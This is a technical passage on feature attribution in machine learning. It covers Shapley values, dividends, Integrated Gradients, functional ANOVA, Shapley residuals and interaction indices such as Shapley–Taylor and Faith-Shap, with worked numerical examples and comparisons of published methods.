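Dividends depend on the value function, just as Shapley values do, because both are computed from the same coalition values. This is true even though computing dividends doesn't require deciding how to split them among the variables. Take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each variable alone is worth 0, and the only non-zero dividend is the pair's, which is 1. With a baseline of (1/2, 1/2), the empty coalition is worth 1/4, each variable alone is worth 1/2, and the pair is worth 1. Each variable then has a dividend of 1/4, and so does the pair, in addition to the 1/4 for the empty coalition.

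| Value function | Dividend of x₁ | Dividend of x₂ | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Baseline (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Marginal, correlation 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Conditional, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The last two rows use the same correlated normal variables as before. With a baseline of (1, 0), the pair has no joint dividend, even though the model multiplies its inputs, because x₁ equals its baseline value. For any baseline r, the pair's dividend is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), so it depends on how far each variable is from its baseline as well as on how the model combines them. The marginal and conditional functions give identical Shapley values, but the pair's dividend is nine times as large under the marginal function.

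The conditional function can also produce a joint dividend when the model has no joint term. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the conditional dividends are 1 for x₁, 0.8 for x₂ and −0.8 for the pair. The negative dividend corrects for the information that the variables share. The conditional function is a poor choice for finding interactions inside a model because it mixes them with correlations in the data. A sum of separate effects has no joint dividends under the single-baseline or marginal function.

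### Integrated Gradients

A coalition switches each variable from its absent value to its present one in a single jump. Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, instead moves all the variables together in a straight line from the baseline r to the input x. At each point on the line, it credits each variable with the slope of the output in that variable's direction, multiplied by the distance the variable moves:

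IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + t(x − r)) dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), because together the credits account for every change in the output along the line.

For the model x₁x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both variables equal t at time t. The slope for x₁ is x₂² = t², which integrates to 1/3, and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which integrates to 2/3. The single-baseline Shapley value gives each variable 1/2, because the entire output of 1 is the pair's dividend.

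Belahcen and Mussard's path rule treats small steps of each variable as players. As the steps became smaller, the rule approached the same shares. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that steps of different variables alternate fairly evenly in a random order, so with many steps almost every order stays close to the straight line.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that Integrated Gradients divides the output of a product of powers in proportion to the exponents when the baseline is zero. In its extreme example, one variable has an exponent of 100 and the other an exponent of 1. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to the first variable, while the Shapley value divides the output equally, which the paper calls unsophisticated.

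The case for using the exponents to divide credit is weaker than it appears because the shares change if the dataset records x₂² instead of x₂, as they do under the path rule. The single-baseline Shapley value stays the same because it uses only the end points. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit affects neither method.

Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₂ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The correct Shapley values for this baseline are 1/2 each, because either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and Najmi report 2.5 and −1.5, which would be correct if an absent variable dropped out of the comparison instead of becoming 0.

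Axioms do not settle the choice between the two methods either, because Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for each. Both theorems require linearity, symmetry, a zero score for unused variables, and scores that do not depend on units. The theorem for the single-baseline Shapley value also requires that if the model's output never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its score. The theorem for Integrated Gradients instead requires proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), proportionality gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

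Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, which can avoid some of the stranger mixed inputs that coalitions create. With a black image as the baseline, the line passes through darker versions of the same picture, whereas coalitions mix black pixels with normal ones. But Integrated Gradients needs gradients, so it can't be used on tree ensembles, and its scores depend on the baseline as much as single-baseline Shapley values do.

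### Oblique projections

Il Idrissi and colleagues propose another value function that takes correlations into account without crediting variables for them. They start by viewing the conditional expectation of f given x₂ as an orthogonal projection, which is the function of x₂ alone that is closest to f in average squared error. In the earlier example, x₁ has a projection of 0.8x₂ because the two variables are correlated, and this projection is the credit that the unused variable receives.

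*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) uses oblique projections to split the model into a sum of pieces, one for each coalition, and shows that the split is unique under certain assumptions. The value of a coalition S is then the sum of the pieces that belong to S and its subsets, so the pieces at a given input are the dividends. The model f = x₁ has only one piece, which belongs to x₁, so x₂ alone is worth 0 and its score is 0.

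Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the proposal with f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and correlated normal variables. The conditional function gives x₁ a score of

x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation. With oblique projections they report simply x₁ + x₁x₂/2. At the input (1, 2) with a correlation of 0.8, the output is 5. The conditional scores are 0 and 4.2, and the oblique scores are 2 and 3. The oblique scores are much easier to connect with the formula, where x₁ adds 1 by itself and shares a product of 2.

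However, the example gives a clean result without showing an advantage over the simplest value function, since a single baseline of (0, 0) also gives 2 and 3 without any projection. The oblique scores add up to the full output of 5, while the conditional scores add up to 4.2, which is the output minus its average of 0.8. The hardest case, in which x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, also remains unsolved. The model f = x₁ could then belong to either variable, so there is no unique split to project onto.

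## What one score per variable leaves out

The Shapley value condenses a game's coalition values into one score per variable. If the analyst subtracts v(no players) from every value, so that the empty coalition is worth 0, a game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 values that can vary freely, one for each non-empty coalition. The Shapley value reduces these to n scores, so many different games must have the same scores.

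### Counting the loss

Dividends make such games easy to construct. We can keep the scores from the three-variable example, 6, 3.5 and 0.5, and choose any dividends for the coalitions with two or more members. The members of each coalition share its dividend equally, and each variable's own dividend is its score minus the shares it receives. The table shows the original model and two others built this way.

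| Dividend | Original | No joint effects | Joint effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a, b | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 0 | −6 |

All three models output 10 when every variable is present and have the same Shapley values. But removing c from the full input lowers the output by 3 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second, and raises it by 2 in the third.

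For any given scores, the analyst can freely choose the dividends of all 2ⁿ − 1 − n coalitions with two or more members. The games with those scores therefore form a space of that dimension, which is 4 for three variables and 1,013 for ten. *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) derives this dimension by writing the Shapley value as a matrix with n rows and 2ⁿ − 1 columns. The matrix has rank n because games without joint effects can produce any set of scores. *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985) uses the fact that two games have the same scores exactly when every player scores zero in the difference between them.

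### Four functions of two inputs

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive-or). Let both inputs be 1, with a baseline of 0.

| Function | x alone | y alone | Both | Shapley values | Effect of removing x from the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| x OR y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Average of x and y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 |
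| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | +1 |

The first three functions have identical scores, although x is indispensable in AND and makes no difference in OR as long as y is present. With exclusive-or, x adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so it scores zero even though changing either input always changes the output. The null player axiom gives zero to any variable that never affects the output, but variables with a large effect can also score zero.

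*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an example about discrimination. A university admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is positive, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The output is positive only when g and d have opposite signs. Suppose g and d are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A woman who applies to the first department gets an output of 0 and is rejected, though a man with the same application would be admitted. The expected output given only her gender is 1, and so is the expected output given only her department. This is therefore the exclusive-or game, and both variables score zero.

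For the other applicants, gender scores 2 for a woman who applies to the second department, −2 for a man who applies to the second, and 0 for a man who applies to the first. An auditor who compared all four cases would see that gender matters, but the rejected woman would not, because she has only her own explanation.

### Adding other scores

One remedy is to report more than one number for each variable. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) distinguish a variable's main effect, which is what it adds when switched on alone, from its total effect, which is the sum of the dividends of every coalition that contains it. The total effect equals the leave-one-out score, so these are the two obvious scores from the beginning. If no joint dividend is negative, the Shapley value lies between them.

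With a single baseline, computing these two extra numbers for every variable takes at most 2n + 2 runs of the model, and they distinguish all four functions in the table. The main and total effects of x are 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, 1/2 and 1/2 for the average, and 1 and −1 for exclusive-or. With three variables, the main and total effects determine the whole game once v(all players) is known. The main effects are the values of the single variables, and subtracting each variable's total effect from v(all players) gives the value of the other two as a pair.

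With four or more variables, single-variable scores no longer always show which variables work together. Compare the models wx + yz and wy + xz, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. In both models, each variable has a main effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a total effect of 1. Every other semivalue is also the same in both, because a semivalue weights coalitions only by their size, and each variable's average contribution to coalitions of any given size is the same in both models. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) credits Amer, Derks and Giménez with proving that such pairs of games exist for four or more players but not for fewer. All the semivalues together determine n² − n + 1 numbers, while specifying a game takes 2ⁿ − 1. That is 13 out of 15 for four players, but only 91 out of 1,023 for ten. An analyst needs a score for the pair to learn whether w is multiplied by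 x or by y.

### Cancellation within one score

In the three-variable example, switching c on can raise or lower the output by 3, and c belongs to the coalition with the largest dividend. Its score is only 0.5 because its share of the joint effect with b, −1.5, offsets most of its share of the joint effect of all three variables, +2. Someone who ranked the variables by score would put c last and might conclude that the model hardly uses it.

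The same thing happens in a model trained on real data. *Shapley Residuals* describes a small decision tree that uses the hour and the light level to predict whether an office is occupied. The coalition values for one record, at hour 10 with a light level of 320, are as follows.

| Known variables | Expected probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| light | 0.40 |
| hour | 0.25 |
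| light, hour | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the probability by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.01, when the hour is known. The average of the two changes is −0.04, so light looks unimportant next to the hour, which scores −0.19.

A score can also carry very little information about the variable's own value. In Kumar and colleagues' model, which multiplies d independent variables with means of zero, every variable receives a score of f(x)/d. With two variables, an x₁ of 2 scores +3 when x₂ is 3 and −3 when x₂ is −3. A plot of x₁'s scores against its values across a dataset would have points on both sides of zero at almost every value. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores in such a model uninformative for anyone who wants to know which change to the data would move the prediction most.

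### Models that single scores describe completely

Nothing is lost if the game has no joint dividends. This is the case for a generalised additive model, which adds up one function per variable:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

The functions can have any shape. As with a scorecard, the Shapley value of variable i under the marginal value function is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the data. An analyst who computes Shapley values for enough records can therefore trace the curve gᵢ, up to a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this holds for the marginal function even when the variables are correlated. For the conditional function, the variables have to be independent.

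They checked the result with the default KernelSHAP software, which only approximates the Shapley values. They trained an additive model on US census data about travel and compared one variable's scores with its curve in the model. The scores lay almost exactly on the curve, including where it jumped.

By efficiency, if every variable's score depended only on its own value, the prediction would be a constant plus one function per variable, so the model would be additive. So in a model with joint effects, at least one variable must get different scores in records where it has the same value. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's income class from the most similar people in the training data. When they plotted the scores for age against age, the points scattered around a general trend. The scatter shrank as they moved the joint effects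 out of the single-variable scores and into separate scores. A plot of many explanations can often show whether a score comes from one variable or from a joint effect, which a single explanation cannot show.

Even in an additive model, a variable's score gives the height of a curve, not its slope. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x scores +2. The curve peaks at x = 1, so any change to x lowers the output, but someone who saw a positive score for an above-average value might try to raise x further. This limitation comes from explaining a single point, since a model with one variable has no joint effects for the score to omit.

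### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians had a way to split any model into separate and joint effects long before SHAP. Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, writes the model as a sum of functions, one for each set of variables:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output, fᵢ is the expected output given xᵢ minus f₀, and fᵢⱼ is the expected output given both variables minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. Larger sets follow the same pattern, which is also the recursive definition of a dividend. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, state the connection precisely: the dividend of a set of variables is its ANOVA function evaluated at the input under explanation. For three variables, the first variable's Shapley value is therefore

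φ₁ = f₁ + (f₁₂ + f₁₃)/2 + f₁₂₃/3.

When the variables are independent, the functions are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The share of that variance due to joint effects measures how much they contribute to the model's behaviour. *Shapley Residuals* compares the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent normal variables of mean 0 and variance 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), every variable scores 1 in both models. Joint effects account for none of the variance in the first model but 80 per cent in the second, where x₁ has a variance of 1 and 2x₂x₃ has a variance of 4.

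When variables are correlated, the variances no longer simply add up. Herren and Hahn (2022) therefore note in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that the Shapley value always splits each dividend equally among its variables, but splits each ANOVA term equally only if the variables are independent. Other definitions of the terms can handle dependence. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses one of them for categorical variables and takes the resulting terms as dividends. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, choose terms that match marginal SHAP values. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each way of splitting a model into such terms corresponds to exactly one value function, provided that v(S) depends only on the values of the variables in S and equals f(x) when all variables are present.

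They also measured how much real classifiers rely on joint effects. Their measure is the average number of variables per function, with each function weighted by its absolute size. It equals 1 for an additive model and would be 35/16, or about 2.2, for the single input in the three-variable example. They compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The additive model was fairly accurate on all four, though some model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

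Single scores may lose little on some datasets, but how much they lose depends on the model as well as the data. A model with a high degree of interaction can still be explainable. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the neighbours.

### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* proposes attaching a warning to each score. Each coalition corresponds to a corner of a cube, and an edge joins any two coalitions that differ by one variable. The edge is labeled with that variable's marginal contribution. Three variables give eight corners and twelve edges, four of which show marginal contributions of c.

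To find c's residual, we keep the contributions on c's four edges and assign zero to the other eight. We then find the game whose changes along all twelve edges fit these numbers with the smallest sum of squared errors. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, proved that this game's value for the full coalition is c's Shapley value. The twelve errors are the Shapley residual. They are all zero exactly when c makes the same contribution to every coalition, so that its score describes it completely.

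For a game with two players, the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is half the absolute value of the pair's dividend. It is 0 for the average of two inputs, 1/2 for both AND and OR, and 1 for exclusive-or. The nonzero residuals for AND and OR show that the scores leave something out, but they don't distinguish the two functions because they are the same size. In the office example, the pair has a dividend of −0.40, so light has a residual of 0.20, five times the size of its score.

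A group of variables also has a residual, which is the edge-by-edge sum of its members' residuals. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are not zero but cancel when added, which shows that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other. With the conditional value function, residuals also depend on correlations in the data. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with correlation ρ between the variables, Kumar and colleagues report residuals of 2ρ for both variables, although the model has no joint term.

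The main drawback of residuals is that computing them requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 variables. The same values are enough to compute the dividends, which show which variables interact and in what direction. The advantage of residuals is that they reduce the dividends to one warning per score. *Shapley Residuals* acknowledges that users might find the warnings hard to interpret and calls for studies with people.

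### Negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that some losses distort the scores in a predictable direction. They define the interaction of i and j in the presence of a coalition T as the amount by which j's arrival changes i's marginal contribution:

Iᵢⱼ(T) = [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j})] − [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

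They then rewrite the Shapley value as what i adds alone plus a weighted sum of all its interactions. With three players, interactions have a weight of 1/3 when T is empty and 1/6 when T has one member. In the three-variable example, c adds nothing alone. Its interaction with b is −3 if a is absent and 3 if a is present, and its interaction with a is 0 if b is absent and 6 if b is present. This gives

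0 + (−3 + 0)/3 + (3 + 6)/6 = 0.5.

A game in which no interaction is negative is called convex. A player joining a coalition in such a game adds at least as much after the coalition grows as before, so all the players have a reason to cooperate, and it makes sense to divide the full total among them. Chang and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for neural networks, where features often duplicate one another. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, redundant features share the credit for a single contribution, and each can receive less than it seems to deserve.

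Their main example is

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where every input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They expect x₈ to score higher than x₄, because it can add 7 to the output and x₄ can add only 4. But x₈ adds 7 only if it is the first of its group to arrive, and 1 otherwise, so its Shapley value is (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The value of x₄ is (4 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.25.

Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), sets negative interactions to zero before adding up all the interactions. It gives 7 to x₈ and 4 to x₄. API equals the Shapley value if the game is convex. Otherwise, its scores can add up to more than the total. In the three-variable example, the scores are 6, 4.5 and 1.5, which sum to 12.

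Whether the original ranking was wrong depends on the question. Removing x₈ from the full input lowers the output by only 1, because three other inputs can supply 6, while removing x₄ lowers it by 3. The Shapley value reflects this, but API does not. API also gives both inputs a score of 1 for OR and for exclusive-or, although the two functions have different Shapley values. For "x AND NOT y", it gives y a score of 0 even though y cancels the whole output. Chang and colleagues accept that negative interactions need more careful handling when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

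They tested API on two image classifiers and a language model. They divided each image into 400 patches and sampled 100 random orders, using gradients to approximate the interactions. For a picture of a red panda, Shapley scores were spread across the image, while API highlighted the eyes, nose and front paws. They then added patches to a blank image, from the highest score to the lowest, until the classifier's output nearly matched its output for the full picture.

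| Method | Average number of patches needed |
|---|---|
| API | 203 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 282 |
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |

This is good evidence that API ranks patches usefully, but the test cannot show that the sizes of the scores are right, because it uses only their order. On two other tests, which added the top 30 per cent of patches or removed the bottom 30 per cent, KernelSHAP sometimes did better. Chang and colleagues suggest that errors in their approximation may be the cause.

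In one of the negative film reviews given to the language model, the highest-scoring words were only "hardly be" under Shapley values, but "can hardly be taken seriously on any level" under API. The longer phrase makes more sense to a reader, but the model may not have relied on all of it.

### When a share is enough

Any summary loses information, but a list of all the dividends would often be too long to be useful. Ten variables have 1,023 dividends, while a letter to a declined applicant should give about four reasons. Fumagalli and colleagues likewise defend the Shapley value as including every joint effect in a form short enough to read.

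The scores also show how to divide the difference between this output and the model's average output fairly among the inputs. Kumar and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that the scores as a set can explain that difference. Dividing it fairly is a separate task from explaining how the model works. In AND, OR and the average of two inputs, the inputs are interchangeable and there is 1 to divide, so a fair division must give each input 1/2. Two business partners might likewise split their profits equally whether they do the same job or depend on each other's skills. With exclusive-or, the output is the same as at the baseline, so there is nothing to divide.

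A variable with a small share can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose the three-variable example is a credit model and the lender declines anyone with an output above 8. The applicant's output is 10, and c accounts for only 0.5 of it, or 5 per cent. A lender that reported only the largest shares would probably leave c out. But returning c to its baseline lowers the output to 7, so that change alone would get the applicant accepted.

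## Scores for groups of variables

Twenty variables have more than a million dividends, but only 210 belong to single variables and pairs. An interaction index limits the size of the groups it scores and folds the dividends of larger coalitions into those scores. If we dropped those dividends instead, the rest would not add up to the right total. In the three-variable example, the dividends of single variables and pairs sum to 4, while the gap to explain is 10.

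In *shapiq*, a paper about a software package for such scores, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The indices they recommend for machine learning all give the Shapley value when the limit is one and the dividends when it is n. For limits in between, the indices can give different scores for the same game.

### Why Shapley's axioms are no longer enough

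Shapley's axioms extend easily to groups. Additivity and symmetry stay much the same. A group that contains a null player scores zero, and efficiency requires the scores of all groups within the size limit to add up to the gap. But *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that these axioms determine a unique set of scores only when the limit is one variable.

For example, suppose the output is 1 when all three variables are present and 0 otherwise, and only groups of at most two variables get scores. Symmetry gives every variable the same score x and every pair the same score y, and efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 1. This equation has many solutions, including x = 1/3 and y = 0, x = 0 and y = 1/3, and x = −1/6 and y = 1/2, so each index needs a further condition to determine the scores.

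### The Shapley interaction index

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a pair of variables, it measures how much one changes the other's marginal contribution, averaged over the coalitions of the remaining variables that might already be present. In the example, b raises a's marginal contribution by 4 without c and by 10 with c, so the pair scores 7. The pair a and c scores 3, and the pair b and c scores 0.

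The weights in the average are the Shapley weights for a game in which the group S joins as a single block. This leads to a short formula in terms of dividends:

I(S) = Σ d(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1),

where T runs over all the coalitions that contain S. The block completes T if it arrives after the |T| − |S| other members, and it has one chance in |T| − |S| + 1 of being last. A pair therefore gets its own dividend plus half of the dividend of all three variables:

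| Pair | Own dividend | Half of the three-way dividend | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| a, c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | −3 | 3 | 0 |

So the pair b and c scores zero, although each variable changes the other's effect by 3, in a direction that depends on a. Joint effects can cancel in a pair's score as they do in a single variable's score.

A recursive axiom sets this index apart. It requires a group's score to equal the change in the score of the rest of the group when one member goes from always absent to always present. For example, a has a Shapley value of 2 when b is always absent and 9 when b is always present, so the pair's score is 7. Tsai and colleagues consider this axiom less natural than Shapley's and suggest that it serves only to make the index unique. That seems harsh to me, since it is sensible to ask how much b changes a's score.

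Their other, more serious objection is that although the index's scores measure interactions, they do not divide the output. Single variables keep their Shapley values, which already add up to the whole gap, so the scores for pairs are added to a total that is already complete. In the example, the singles sum to 10 and the pairs sum to another 10.

The Banzhaf interaction index, also due to Grabisch and Roubens, weights all coalitions equally and has the same problem. With only three variables, each pair has just two contexts, so both indices give the pairs the same scores.

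### Three ways to restore the total

The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced in 2020, gives each group below the size limit only its own dividend. Under the interaction distribution axiom, only groups of the largest permitted size share the dividends of larger coalitions. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this axiom means that these groups share each larger dividend equally. With a limit of two, each pair in the example gets a third of the three-way dividend of 6. The pairs score 6, 2 and −1, and the single variables keep their dividends of 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 10.

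Bordt and von Luxburg took another route with their n-Shapley values, where n stands for the limit on group size. They keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones until the total is right. With a limit of two, the correction subtracts from each variable's Shapley value half the score of every pair it belongs to:

a: 6 − (7 + 3)/2 = 1
b: 3.5 − (7 + 0)/2 = 0
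c: 0.5 − (3 + 0)/2 = −1

The single-variable scores now sum to 0 and the pair scores to 10. For higher limits, the corrections come from the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6. When the limit rises from two to three in the example, each pair's score falls by 3, which is half of the three-way score of 6, and each single variable's score rises by 1, which is a sixth of it.

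| Limit | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

The first row contains the Shapley values and the last contains the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the sequence always ends with the dividends, but the scores need not move steadily toward them. The score of a goes from 6 down to 1 and back up to 2, so an analyst should not treat the scores for a limit of two as approximate dividends.

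Faith-Shap starts from the idea of approximation. Add up the scores of all the groups inside a coalition, and the sum should come as close as possible to the coalition's value. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, with no error allowed for the empty coalition or the full one. As Muschalik and colleagues state the criterion, a coalition of t out of n players has weight

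1/C(n − 2, t − 1),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With ten variables, a coalition of one has a weight of 1 and a coalition of five has a weight of 1/70. If the limit is one, the best fit is the Shapley value. For higher limits, Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index is a best fit of this general kind and also satisfies the extended versions of Shapley's axioms.

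In the example, all six coalitions of one or two variables have a weight of 1, so we can find the best fit by hand. The dividends of singles and pairs reproduce those six values exactly but give 4 for the full coalition instead of 10. When only singles and pairs have scores, the full coalition's fitted value equals the sum of the three pairs' fitted values minus the sum of the three singles' fitted values. To raise it by 6 with the smallest squared error, we raise each pair's fitted value by 1 and lower each single's by 1. The singles then score 1, 0 and −1. The fitted value for a and b together is 8, so the pair scores 8 − 1 − 0 = 7, and the other two pairs score 3 and 0.

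These scores match the n-Shapley values, since the two methods differ only when four or more variables have a joint effect. For a limit of two, the table shows how much of a t-variable coalition's dividend (t at least 3) goes to each pair and each single variable in it.

| Index | Each pair | Each single variable |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0 |
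| n-Shapley values | 1/(t − 1) | −(t − 2)/(2t) |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) |

For a joint effect of four variables, each pair gets 1/6 under Shapley–Taylor, 1/3 under n-Shapley values and 3/10 under Faith-Shap. The last two offset their larger pair scores by giving each single variable a negative score, −1/4 under n-Shapley values and −1/5 under Faith-Shap.

### What each index gives up

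All three indices satisfy efficiency, but they differ in how well they reproduce the values of the smaller coalitions. For each coalition in the three-variable example, the table compares the sum of the scores inside it with the model's actual value.

| Coalition | Actual value | Shapley values alone | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
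| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| a, b | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| a, c | 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 3 |
| b, c | −2 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 85 | 12 | 6 |

Adding pairs removes most of the error with any of the indices. Shapley–Taylor is exact for each variable alone, and all of its error is in the pairs. Faith-Shap has half the squared error but is slightly off for all six of the smaller coalitions. Dropping the three-way dividend would make all six exact but leave an error of 6 in the prediction itself. If the model has a joint effect among more variables than the limit allows, the scores cannot match every coalition's value. If it has no such effect, all three efficient indices return the dividends exactly.

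Tsai and colleagues complain that Shapley–Taylor assigns too much to the largest groups, which makes the scores of both large and small groups less informative. Faith-Shap is open to a similar complaint. It gives c a score of −1, yet switching c on alone does nothing. The −1 is a coefficient in an approximation, where it offsets pair scores that give c too much credit. A loan officer who saw it would surely conclude that c counts against the applicant. In Shapley–Taylor, a single variable's score at least has a plain meaning, the effect of switching that variable on alone.

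I would therefore use Faith-Shap to predict the model's output for other combinations of present and absent variables, and Shapley–Taylor for a list that people will read one line at a time. The Shapley interaction index is enough if you only want to know whether two particular variables interact on average. Muschalik and colleagues note that the n-Shapley values with a limit of two are also a best fit, under slightly different weights, so they should usually be close to Faith-Shap.

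The efficient indices are all consistent with the Shapley value. If we split each pair's score equally between its members, variable a gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 under Shapley–Taylor and 1 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 6 under Faith-Shap. This works for any index that satisfies the extended axioms, because splitting its group scores equally produces a rule for single variables that satisfies Shapley's original four. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to draw a bar chart in which each variable's bar combines its own score with its shares of the scores for pairs, triples and larger groups, adding up to its Shapley value. In their chart for a random forest that predicts income, very large groups account for much of the bars, so a list of pairs would leave out much of what the model does.

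All of these scores depend on the value of every coalition, so larger models require estimates or special structure, such as the graph-shaped inputs in *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026).

### Merging variables into one player

An analyst can also keep the list short by treating several variables as one player, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with credit limit, balance and utilisation. Suppose we merge b and c, so that they are always present or absent together. Only four coalition values remain: 0 for none, 2 for a, −2 for the merged pair and 10 for everything. Variable a contributes 2 if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so it scores the average, 7. The merged pair contributes −2 or 8, so it scores 3. When b and c were separate players, a scored 6, and b and c scored 4 in total.

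The whole difference comes from the three-way dividend of 6. Player a gets a third of it when b and c are separate players, and half when they are merged. Either way, b and c keep all of their own dividend of −3, and a gets half of the dividend of 4 that it shares with b. In general, merging a group changes how a coalition's dividend is divided only if the coalition contains at least two members of the group and at least one player outside it.

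Merged scores are sometimes clearly better. In the earlier example, where a prediction needed A and either of two copies, B and C, the separate scores were 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Merging B and C gives 1/2 to A and 1/2 to the copies, the same scores A and B had before C was added. For variables that carry different information, such as income and age, I see no comparable reason to prefer one set of scores.

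The Banzhaf value partly avoids the problem. Its scores for b and c are 3 and 0, and the merged pair scores 3. A merged pair's Banzhaf value always equals the sum of its two members' values, a property that game theorists call 2-efficiency. The property does not extend to larger groups. The three variables' Banzhaf values sum to 8.5, but merging all three gives a single player that scores 10. Merging b and c also changes the score of a, from 5.5 to 7.

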